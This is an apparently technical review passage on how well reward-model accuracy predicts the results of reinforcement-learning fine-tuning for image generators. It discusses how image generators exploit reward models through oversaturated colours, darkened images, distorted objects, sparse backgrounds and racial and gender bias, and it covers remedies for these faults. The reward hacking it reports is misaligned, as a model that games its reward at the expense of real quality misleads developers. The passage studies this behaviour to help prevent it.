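Some choices favour the new model more directly. Wang and colleagues selected training prompts for which RationalRewards scored the generator's first images below 3 out of 4. Another judge might score the same images highly, which would leave less room for improvement by its standard. Luo and colleagues averaged four passes for EditScore but report no averaging for the general judges. With a single pass, EditScore-7B's lead in accuracy over Qwen2.5-VL-72B falls from 10.6 points to 3.8.

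A method can also perform much worse when a competing team runs it than when its developers do. Zhao and colleagues tested a reward from an earlier project, Edit-R1, which reads a score from a general model's output probabilities. The policy they trained with it fell to 4.06 on GEdit-Bench. The same paper lists a score of 7.76 for the editor that Edit-R1's developers trained. Those developers used about 27,000 training samples, compared with 2,400 in Zhao and colleagues' runs, so the low score may be due more to the training setup than to the reward.

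Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did nearly the same training run. Both trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT and Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, starting from a score of 60.71 on UniGenBench++, but they used different prompts and instructions for the judge. Zhao and colleagues reached 67.79. Wang and colleagues reported 66.71, although their category scores average 62.7. The two results are about one point apart using the reported score and five using the category average, which is about as much as the reward models differ within each study.

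Automated graders also make these comparisons harder to interpret, because most are general vision-language models with their own biases. A reward model that shares the grader's biases has an advantage even if people would not prefer the images from the policy trained on it. DiT-Reward reduces this risk by using two graders from different companies, and HPSv3++ avoids it with a human study.

### Where accuracy predicted the outcome

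In the table's main comparisons, whenever two reward models in the same study differed in accuracy by at least eight points, the more accurate one produced the better policy. There are six such comparisons, but five involve the same four runs by Luo and colleagues, so the evidence is weaker than six independent comparisons would be. It still supports using held-out accuracy to reject weak reward models, and Malik and colleagues found much the same in language models.

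Results were mixed when reward models differed in accuracy by about three to six points. RationalRewards beat less accurate reward models on both editors, but the larger Qwen3-VL judge mostly lost to the smaller one despite its higher accuracy. Accuracy was of little use when the gap was below three points, as it usually is between the reward models developers have to choose from. GPT-4.1 beat the slightly more accurate EditScore-7B, DiT-Reward beat the slightly less accurate HPSv3, and RationalRewards clearly beat a judge with the same score on MMRB2.

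Held-out accuracy also did not indicate whether training would improve the generator at all. HPSv3 is right on 76.9% of HPDv3 pairs, while Qwen3-VL-32B is right on 64.1% of the harder MMRB2 pairs. Yet GPT-5 rated the policy trained with HPSv3 below the untrained generator on average, while training with Qwen3-VL-32B improved all three of Wang and colleagues' text-to-image generators. The result depended on the generator, the settings and the length of training, none of which a held-out test covers.

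No published study has yet trained several policies on each of a set of reward models with a planned range of accuracies and asked people to compare the results with those of the generator before fine-tuning. Such a study would take 25 training runs with five reward models and five seeds each. Wang and colleagues say in their main text that fine-tuning one generator takes about 384 GPU-hours, so the 25 runs would need roughly 9,600.

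## How image generators exploit reward models that passed the accuracy test

Benchmark scores can show that a fine-tuned generator got worse, but to see how, researchers have to look at the images during training and compare them with the reward. Those who did so in 2025 and 2026 found that generators increasingly produce whatever the reward model overrates. The resulting faults differ between reward models and include garish colours, gloomy lighting and empty backgrounds. Ordinary preference pairs rarely isolate such faults, so a reward model can fail to penalise them and still score well on a held-out test.

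### Scores that rise while images get worse

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO against several reward models in turn. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated around step 160. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images, the images gradually became unnaturally dark as the score rose.

HPSv2 orders 83.3% of the HPDv2 pairs correctly, so it would have passed most accuracy checks. Other reward models didn't detect the damage either:

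| Measure | Before training | After training with HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.13 | 6.20 |
| UniGenBench, overall | 61.30 | 58.77 |
| UniGenBench, style | 83.90 | 75.20 |
| GenEval, overall | 62.92 | 59.31 |
| GenEval, counting | 71.56 | 62.81 |

The first three measures, which predict how much people will like an image, all went up, while the others, which check whether the image contains what the prompt describes, all went down. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all use CLIP networks, so they may well share a bias toward strong colours. A developer who checks one against another may repeat the same mistake.

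The held-out test probably didn't reveal this because vivid colour helps predict which of two ordinary images people prefer. If people tend to choose the more colourful one, a reward model that favours colour gets more pairs right. The test contains few pictures as saturated as those the policy eventually makes, so it can't show that the score keeps rising after people stop liking the extra colour.

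### Do small score gaps cause the drift?

Wang and colleagues blame group normalisation, which turns tiny score gaps into full-sized advantages. They point out that HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and that images from the generator trained with HPSv2 collapsed sooner. That fits their explanation, but the two reward models differ in many other ways.

Scores can also move closer together during a run. The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores, for example, fell from 1.07 to 0.82. Normalising by the standard deviation would therefore make an error of fixed size count about 30% more at the end of the run than at the start.

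The HPSv3++ paper gives two reasons why the spread of scores narrows. The policy's images become more alike, which would narrow even a perfect reward model's scores. They also move away from the images HPSv3 was trained on, and HPSv3 seems to separate unfamiliar images less well. Within groups of images from Qwen-Image, which was absent from HPSv3's training data, the standard deviation of the scores was 2.79. It doubled to 5.63 after training on labelled Qwen-Image pairs. For the familiar Stable Diffusion 1.5, it barely changed, from 3.53 to 3.65. The paper doesn't separate the two causes in its RL example, so part of the fall in spread may be harmless. A held-out test can't detect the fall because it takes place before RL begins.

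Wang and colleagues tested their remedy, win rates from a pairwise judge, against ordinary scores. They also tried a useful control, in which they kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates:

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
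| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

In the published images, the conversion alone removed much of the dark drift. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gap between the second row and the last. The rest came with the switch to a different reward model.

Win rates are still divided by their standard deviation, so converting raw scores to win rates probably helps by limiting the influence of outliers instead. If one image in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.65 with raw scores. With win rates, the best image's advantage is about 1.53 however large its lead, so a feature that the reward model greatly overrates has less effect.

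Flipping 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the method's UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random flips do less harm than a consistent bias, such as the one towards oversaturated or dark images. Pairwise judging raises scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16.

### Distorted objects that reward models overlook

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what different kinds of reward do to the same generator. They used Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token instead of by denoising, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it with four rewards:

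- HPSv2, for human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to itself. HPSv2 led to bright backgrounds, unrealistic, oversaturated colours and images that matched their prompts less well. Metrics in that run began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes with centred objects, which are easy to check but less varied and less attractive. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier progress, but the images still looked saturated.

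All four rewards left the same kind of fault in place, which Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts. Tennis rackets were bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and one human body had merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs in which both images had the same prompt but only one contained artifacts. They counted how often each reward model gave the clean image the higher score, with half credit for ties:

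| Reward model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about seven points, so HPSv2 did no better than guessing. A general preference test would hardly reveal this. If 5% of its pairs depend on a structural fault, a reward model that guesses on those pairs instead of getting 90% right loses only two points of overall accuracy.

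Hong and colleagues interpret the artifacts as a loophole that the policy exploits. The numbers for HPSv2 support a weaker claim, because a reward model that favours neither clean nor distorted images doesn't push the policy towards artifacts, though it doesn't help remove them either. The aesthetic predictor is more worrying because it favoured the distorted image more often than chance would explain.

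Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward, shown in the last row. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled images. If some of those images also appear in the 202 pairs, the 80% figure is too high.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of the existing rewards and trained again. GPT-4o graded the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge:

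| Reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

HPSv2 made the smaller generator's images more realistic and the larger one's less realistic. The larger generator started from a much higher level of realism, so it had further to fall. The same reward model, with the same accuracy, can therefore help a weak generator and harm a stronger one. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in both cases, though aesthetics were somewhat worse than with HPSv2 alone.

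The size of that improvement is uncertain, because GPT-4o and ArtifactReward may share ideas of what looks real that people would not agree with.

### Richer images that score lower

An exploit can also consist of leaving things out. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argued in 2025 that many reward models penalise detail that the prompt doesn't mention. They explain it with an approximate formula for the CLIP score, in which $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text share, and $I(v)$ and $I(t)$ are the total information in each:

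$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

If the prompt contains 10 units of information, a plain image with 12 units, 9 of them shared with the prompt, scores 0.82. A richer image with 20 units, including all 10 from the prompt, scores 0.71. CLIP doesn't calculate these quantities, so the formula is more an analogy than a derivation, but it shows how a score for matching the text could discourage backgrounds and texture.

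In a test of this idea, a language model expanded short prompts into detailed ones, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo generated images from both. The images from the detailed prompts had a clearly lower average score on CLIP (0.326, compared with 0.340) and a lower one on ImageReward (0.914, compared with 0.955). Their average PickScore was only very slightly lower, at 22.012 compared with 22.034, a difference of about 3% of the increase that training on PickScore later produced.

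A second test suggests the opposite for PickScore. It compared images from detailed prompts with older images that users of the Pick-a-Pic app had preferred. PickScore gave the newer image the higher score in 75% of pairs, and CLIP did so in 53%. Ba and colleagues assumed that the image from the detailed prompt was better, without asking people to compare the pairs. That assumption is reasonable on average but surely wrong in some cases.

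After fine-tuning with PickScore, the generator had the highest aesthetic score of all the versions, but its style and colours looked distorted, and its GenEval score for colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74. An older preference set would do little to reveal a bias against detail, because images from early generators often differ mainly in whether they contain the requested objects at all. The image that matches the text better is therefore usually also the one people prefer.

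### Biases that the human labels may share

Some faults in a reward model don't count as mistakes on a held-out test. If the annotators have a bias, a model that copies it will agree with them more often.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) audited several common reward models for demographic bias. The researchers kept three fast generators fixed, rather than fine-tuning them, and repeatedly adjusted the random starting noise to raise the finished image's score. For comparison, they did the same with a score that measures only fine visual detail and has no training data.

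Optimising for PickScore made images of women much more sexualised. The share of images that an automated classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. HPS and ImageReward had a different effect. The researchers started from images of people of different races, with prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" that didn't mention race, and classified each person's apparent race before and after:

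| Optimised score | Black to White | Asian to White | White, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail only (control) | 10.4% | 15.0% | 90.3% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 30.6% | 78.4% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 83.7% | 96.7% |
| HPS | 86.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% |

The control is important because the classification is automated. It shows that optimisation and classifier errors together change about 10% of Black subjects to White, so they can't explain a rate of 80% or more.

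The bias also appears without any optimisation. When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For many occupations, the scores also followed the gender balance in the United States, with higher scores for men in jobs that mostly men do.

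A normal preference test has no such matched sets. Its pairs differ in many ways at once, and its single accuracy figure would not show a demographic pattern. The audit adjusted the noise for individual images, whereas reinforcement learning changes the generator's parameters over thousands of prompts, so the audit doesn't establish how strong the effect would be in reinforcement learning. But both methods optimize for higher scores, so the effect is likely to be in a similar direction.

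### What people thought of the results

The audit is unusual in reporting how often a fault occurs. Most papers on reward hacking show a few images the researchers picked and don't report how common the fault is in a random sample. When they do give a figure for quality, it often comes from another reward model, and the HPSv2 run shows how misleading such a figure can be.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO, using PickScore as the reward. Training raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82. Expert annotators then compared images from the trained and original generators on 100 prompts, judging quality, aesthetics and match to the prompt separately. The trained generator did worse than the original on quality, which covered fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from distortions. A generator trained with a reward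 for legible text did worse than the original on both quality and aesthetics.

Their own method updates the reward model, PickScore, during training. They compare the policy's images with reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. Whenever the policy's images score higher on average, they take this as a sign of hacking and train PickScore to tell the two sets apart, with the reference images as the good examples.

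The resulting policy reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as ordinary training. Yet annotators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of error of about nine points for 100 prompts. Two policies with nearly the same proxy reward can therefore differ greatly in true reward. The new method didn't completely remove PickScore's bias, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it still tends to lower image quality compared with the original generator.

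Replacing PickScore with a reward based on DINO, a general vision network not trained on preferences, gave better results. The new reward used DINO to distinguish the policy's images from reference images. Annotators preferred the resulting policy to the original generator on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and to the PickScore-trained policy on quality in 93.5%. Part of the gain probably comes from the reference images, because they came from a stronger generator that the policy was learning to imitate.

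### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking?

The standard reply to such examples is that the developers should have used a KL penalty to keep the fine-tuned generator close to the original, whose images are more like those in the held-out test.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that the penalty mainly delays reward exploitation. It slowed the rise in reward, but once runs with and without it had reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. Preference rewards led to repeated styles and colours, and the GenEval reward led to simplified or missing backgrounds. The paper gives no measurements for this comparison, so it is an informed observation rather than a precise result. Gao and colleagues found something similar in language models, where the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

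Mao and colleagues measured how much the penalty reduced the gains from training. With it, PickScore rose only to 21.84, about an eighth of the gain without it. Text accuracy reached 0.80, compared with 0.58 before training and 0.91 without the penalty. They found the penalty's strength hard to set, because a strong penalty prevented learning and a weak one didn't prevent hacking. But they published results for only one setting per reward, and a more careful search might have found a better compromise.

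Liu and colleagues, who developed Flow-GRPO, report contrary evidence. With a well-chosen KL penalty, their policy could reach about the same GenEval score as without one and keep much better image quality, although training took longer. The penalty therefore seems to have prevented some of the damage rather than only delaying it.

The type of reward may explain part of the disagreement. Many different images can satisfy GenEval, and a penalty can favour those that keep the original generator's backgrounds and style. But when a preference model overrates saturated colours, oversaturation itself raises the score, so the policy can't get the highest rewards without it. The type of reward can't explain all of the disagreement, because Liang and colleagues saw backgrounds disappear with GenEval too.

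In theory, a penalty of fixed strength affects both how fast training proceeds and where it ends. In the earlier example with one flawed image in 1,000, doubling the penalty would cut the share of flawed images at the optimum from 96% to 13%. But it would also weaken the incentive for every real improvement, and a developer who doesn't know how much the reward model overrates the flaw can't calculate the right strength.

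Combining rewards has similar limits. When Liang and colleagues added a preference reward to GenEval, the backgrounds came back and hacking started later, but with enough training the generator could still end up relying on the shortcuts. They recommend stopping training early. Wang and colleagues also saw only a partial improvement when they added CLIP to HPSv2.

### Are more accurate reward models harder to exploit?

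Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that less accurate reward models are easier to exploit because they depend more on superficial features. They classify CLIP (60.3% accurate) and HPS (72.9%) as weak, and ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%) as strong. In a run that optimised only CLIP, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps, while the HPS score fell by 2.8% and the HP score by 4.4%. Their method uses a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse, then removes the weak reward model responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

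ICT and HP come from the 2025 paper on image detail, which has several of the same authors. ICT scores how fully an image expresses the prompt without penalising extra detail, and HP judges the image alone. The earlier paper gives the same accuracy figures and shows how they arise. Each is an average over three kinds of pair, but people had labelled only one kind. The other two pair an older image with one from a detailed prompt, which the researchers assumed was better:

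| Reward model | Pairs labelled by people | New image against preferred old one | New image against rejected old one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% | 63.8% | 60.3% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 72.9% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| HP | 65.0% | 100% | 100% | 88.5% |

ICT and HP have high averages only because of the last two kinds of pair. They were trained on pairs of the same kind, and their perfect scores may partly come from recognising the newer images. On the pairs that people labelled, they are about as accurate as CLIP and clearly less accurate than PickScore.

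ICT and CLIP were only 0.4 percentage points apart in accuracy on the human-labelled pairs, but training with them gave very different results. The 2025 experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by passing the reward model's gradients back into the generator, which is more direct than reinforcement learning and may make exploitation easier. With CLIP as the reward, training collapsed and the GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13, while with ICT it rose to 0.71. In a separate comparison on 300 prompts, people preferred the HP-trained generator's images to the original's 71% of the time.

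## Checks closer to the use: best-of-N, matched samples and pilot runs

Pair accuracy is usually measured on images from other generators, and a full training run can take hundreds of GPU-hours. Several checks are closer to the intended use than pair accuracy and need less compute than full training. They work best on images from the generator that the developer plans to fine-tune. The simplest is best-of-N, in which people or an automated grader compare the reward model's top-scored images with ordinary output.

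### Does accuracy predict which images a model picks?

Hu and colleagues tested this for MMRB2. For each task, they took a stronger and a weaker generator, made eight outputs per prompt, and had seven general judges choose the best in a knockout tournament. They then scored the winners with each task's usual metric. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on MMRB2 and the score of its picks was above 0.8 for every task and generator. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%.

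With only seven judges, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.97, although finding it across several tasks makes a fluke less likely. The judges also compared two images at a time, as they did in the benchmark, so the result doesn't cover the pointwise scoring that most training runs use.

Luo and colleagues used EditScore-7B to pick the best of N edits from each of three editors, OmniGen2, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. Averaging four scoring passes, which raises EditScore-7B's accuracy, also gave better picks than a single pass. Best-of-N selection improved OmniGen2 the most and Qwen-Image-Edit the least, so they chose OmniGen2 for their main training runs. However, these improvements didn't predict which editor would gain most from training. OmniGen2 gained 0.40 points on GEdit-Bench with Flow-GRPO, while FLUX.1 Kontext gained 0.72, apparently with the same algorithm.

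In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared ImageReward with PickScore and HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, under both selection and fine-tuning, with people judging the results. It is the only such comparison of several reward models. They fine-tuned the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, by passing the reward model's gradients directly into it, which is not reinforcement learning. The win rates are against the original generator.

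| Measure | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 60.79% | 62.78% | 65.14% |
| Best-of-64, user prompts | 67.24% | 72.16% | 73.33% |
| Best-of-64, specially written prompts | 69.15% | 72.73% | 74.42% |
| Fine-tuning, user prompts | 52.86% | 56.91% | 58.38% |
| Fine-tuning, specially written prompts | 52.86% | 55.09% | 58.67% |

The order is the same in every row, which is encouraging, but two random rankings of three models agree one time in six. ImageReward's lead over PickScore is also too small to be strong evidence. Telling 72.16% from 73.33% would take about 11,000 independent comparisons per model, but the whole evaluation on user prompts recorded 3,679 wins across all seven versions of the generator.

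In the same paper, annotators marked the best of eight images for each of 371 prompts. HPS gave its highest score to the marked image for 39.9% of prompts, PickScore for 38.3% and ImageReward for 39.6%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. ImageReward was therefore no better than HPS at finding the single best image, despite leading it by more than four points in pair accuracy, but it ranked the best image in its top four more often (90.8%, compared with 83.3%). This check needs only one human choice per prompt, and the developer can reuse those choices for every new reward model.

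### The best picker depends on the generator

Results from 2026 are less clear-cut. Su and colleagues ran best-of-50 with eight reward models and scored the selected images with GenEval. In this table, VQAScore is the probability that a general model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

| Reward model | Accuracy, ImageReward set | Accuracy, matching descriptions | SD-Turbo, GenEval | FLUX.1-schnell, GenEval |
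|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' model | 66.3% | 85.3% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% | 62.4% | 75.5% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% | 62.0% | 74.5% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% | 61.2% | 74.9% |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 79.2% | 61.1% | 75.3% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% | 57.9% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% | 75.7% |

CLIP came last on SD-Turbo and second on FLUX.1-schnell. Some of that difference is luck, since five models finished within 1.2 points of each other on FLUX.1-schnell, but CLIP's lead of about four points over HPSv2 and PickScore there is harder to attribute to luck.

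Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs predicted these results poorly. Its rank correlation with the GenEval score was 0.55 for SD-Turbo and 0.14 for FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 0.74 and 0.64 for accuracy on matching descriptions. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the difference makes sense because GenEval also tests whether the image matches the text. A developer who wants better counting should therefore measure the reward model's accuracy on counting.

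The number of images per prompt also affects how the models compare. With four images per prompt on SD-Turbo, all eight models scored between 52.9% and 55.4%, and CLIP was slightly ahead of HPSv3. With 50 images, HPSv3 led CLIP by five points.

To estimate the error at each N, Su and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt once and drew 200 random groups of N from them. At N = 4, the standard deviation between draws was about 1.3 points. The draws aren't strictly necessary for the average. If a prompt has M images with no tied scores, the image ranked i-th from the bottom is the best of a random group of N with probability

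$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

so a developer can weight each image's grade by this number and add up the results. Neither method captures the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and at N = 50 the random draws show no error at all because every draw contains the same images. Resampling whole prompts fills that gap.

The clearest negative result comes from outside image generation. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models without human preference labels and used them to pick among 16 captions or answers from a vision-language model. Higher benchmark accuracy predicted neither a larger nor a smaller gain. On hard questions, for example, their 2-billion-parameter version picked correct answers 3.6 points more often than the 8-billion-parameter version, even though the larger one had the higher benchmark score.

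These models are unusual because each adds only one trained layer to a frozen network, and the outputs were text. Still, the explanation probably applies to images too. Benchmark pairs contain other models' mistakes, and a reward model can be good at detecting those but poor at detecting the mistakes of the generator in use.

### Why best-of-N is a mild test

Best-of-N can only choose among images that the generator already makes. Its KL divergence from the original generator is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, as in the language-model experiments. This bound is 1.2 nats at N = 8 and 3.2 nats at N = 64. No image can become more than N times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from a policy that has already changed.

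Suppose 0.1% of a generator's images have a flaw that makes the reward model greatly overrate them. In best-of-64, a flawed image wins whenever the group contains one, which happens for 6.2% of prompts. The policy in the earlier theoretical example, which had moved by 6.4 nats, made flawed images 96% of the time. A developer who looks only at the average quality of the selected images could easily miss the flawed 6.2%.

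But best-of-64 makes this flaw 62 times as common, so it is easier to spot by looking at the pictures. About 12 of the picks for 200 prompts would have it, compared with two of the 1,000 pairs in an ordinary test. Looking through the picks for a recurring fault may therefore be more useful than the win rate. It still won't reveal exploits that the original generator never produces, such as colours far stronger than any in its normal output.

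The 2023 fine-tuning experiment raised the average ImageReward score on user prompts from 0.11 to only 0.61, while best-of-64 selection with ImageReward raised it to 1.34. The agreement between selection and fine-tuning may therefore not hold for longer fine-tuning runs, which could push the score further.

An experiment by Su and colleagues shows how much best-of-N can miss. They trained a second version of their reward model on ordinary preference pairs, without the pairs of descriptions. Both versions were right on 66.3% of the ImageReward pairs. In best-of-N, the second version was only slightly worse, and only for some generators and some values of N.

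The two versions performed very differently as rewards for reinforcement learning. With the version trained on preferences alone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With the other version, it rose to 61.5%. An automated predictor of beauty gave both policies the same average score, 6.42, so it would not have revealed the difference either.

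### Test on the images that training will produce

During training, the reward model often scores images that look different from the generator's normal output, such as Flow-GRPO's rough 10-step images. Su and colleagues also used 10 steps and turned off classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt. They describe the original generator's images at these settings as relatively poor. A reward model's accuracy on polished 40-step images is weak evidence of how well it ranks such training images, so the test images should have the same number of steps, resolution and guidance as the training images.

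The difference is much larger for methods that score unfinished images. They do this because a single score at the end doesn't show which denoising step caused a mistake. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to score the network's current guess at the finished picture at each of 40 denoising steps. All the scores were low up to step 15. The better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores could generally separate good results from bad ones only after step 30. Their fine-tuning method therefore takes its score at a random point in the last ten steps.

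In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for unfinished images from an image generator's network and trained it on images with different amounts of noise. But they trust it only around timestep 602, on a scale from about 1,000 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished image). To score a noisier image, they first denoise it to that point without adding randomness.

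To find such a limit, a developer can take held-out pairs, add noise to both images, and measure accuracy at each noise level. An average over all levels would hide the problem, because high accuracy on nearly finished images could offset chance-level accuracy on the noisiest ones. If the method scores the network's prediction of the finished image, as Xu and colleagues' does, the test should use those predictions.

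### Measuring score spread and score noise

Score spread and score noise need no human labels. The developer generates several images per prompt with the training settings and scores each one $k$ times. The noise variance $n^2$ is the variance of repeated scores for the same image, averaged over all images. The variance of the images' mean scores within a prompt still contains some of that noise, so the spread $s$ follows from

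$$s^2 = \text{variance of the mean scores} - \frac{n^2}{k}$$

For example, suppose four scores of the same image have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the mean scores of different images have a standard deviation of 2.0. Then $s^2 = 4 - 2.25/4 = 3.44$, and the spread $s$ is 1.85. With a single pass, the spread is 1.24 times the noise, and the reward model puts 78% of pairs in the same order as it would without noise. Averaging four passes halves the noise and raises that share to 88%.

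With four passes, Luo and colleagues' EditScore-7B still runs at 43% of its single-pass speed, because the passes share the work of processing the images. Scoring 1,600 edits four times each would take less than two minutes on four H100 processors.

For a model such as HPSv3, whose score noise is close to zero, a developer can instead measure how much the score moves after changes that people wouldn't care about, such as cropping a few pixels, saving the file at slightly lower quality or rewording the prompt. If it moves as much as it does between different images for the same prompt, many of the advantages in training will depend on trivial details.

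These measurements can only rule out a reward model whose preferences are too faint or too unstable to learn from.

### Deliberately flawed images

Hong and colleagues' pairs with structural faults tested for one specific weakness, and a developer can build similar tests for any fault that matters.

Wrong content is the easiest fault to produce in quantity. Li and colleagues changed one fact in a prompt, such as a colour or a number, and generated images from both versions with the same random seed, so that the images would differ mainly in that fact. The image from the changed prompt serves as the flawed image for the original prompt. They made 1,212 pairs this way in five GPU-hours and used them for training, but the same pairs would work as a test.

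People still have to check the results, because a generator may leave out the change or render the original prompt incorrectly. Khan and colleagues reviewed images from GPT-Image-1.5, a strong commercial generator, and removed 25% to 30% of them for wrong content, visible faults or unwanted styles.

Su and colleagues might have foreseen the failure in their reinforcement-learning runs with a targeted test. The two versions of their reward model were tied on general preferences, but they scored 62.4% and 68.0% on MJ-Bench's alignment pairs, where people had marked which of two generated images matched the prompt better. On counting, they scored 66.1% and 75.0%.

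Faults of degree, such as strong colours or darkness, need more than one flawed version, because people may like a little extra colour but dislike a lot. The developer can raise the saturation of the same image in five or six steps, ask people which version they like best, and check whether the reward model's score peaks near the same point. If the score is still rising at the last step, training will reward the policy for saturation at least that high. For editing, the set should also include unedited copies of the original picture.

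### Short pilot runs

A pilot run, unlike these tests, lets the policy itself search for weaknesses in the reward model. The developer briefly trains the generator with each remaining reward model, saves checkpoints, and has people compare images from each checkpoint with images from the original generator. The warning sign is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the human win rate falls.

A pilot can be too short. A run of 200 steps would have shown the damage that appeared around step 160 in Wang and colleagues' run with HPSv2, but not the damage that appeared around step 1,020 in the DiT-Reward comparison. It is probably better to continue the pilot until the proxy reward reaches the level planned for the full run than to fix the number of steps. The reward reaches that level sooner with a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty.

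Such shortcuts can also lower image quality themselves. Khan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward, once with normal Flow-GRPO and once with a fast version that leaves out guidance and the KL penalty and takes a tenth of the time. The images' average HPSv3 score was 6.66 before training, 7.13 after the normal run and 4.45 after the fast one. Both runs used the same reward, so a developer who sees quality fall in a fast pilot should repeat it with more cautious settings before blaming the reward model.

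It also helps to run the pilot with two random seeds for each candidate reward model. If runs with the same reward model differ as much as runs with different ones, the pilot can't rank the candidates, though it may still reveal a serious exploit.

### Relabelling images from the trained policy

After the pilot run, the developer can generate new image pairs from the last checkpoint, have people label them, and calculate pair accuracy again. This tests the reward model on the kind of images it would score next.

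Some decline in accuracy is normal, because people also find images harder to compare as they become more alike. Having several annotators label each pair helps show how much of the decline this accounts for. If accuracy falls from 70% to 58% while agreement between annotators stays the same, the reward model is becoming less reliable on the new images. If agreement falls just as much, harder pairs may explain most of the drop.

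The new labels can also improve the reward model. Li and colleagues generated groups of images with Qwen-Image, used an object detector to check which ones matched the prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 3,000 pairs of correct and incorrect images. They then tested best-of-12 on 160 difficult prompts:

| How the image was chosen | Images that passed the check |
|---|---|
| At random | 76.5% |
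| By a reward model trained only on image captions | 70.0% |
| By CLIP | 79.5% |
| By the reward model trained on the generator's own images | 81.9% |
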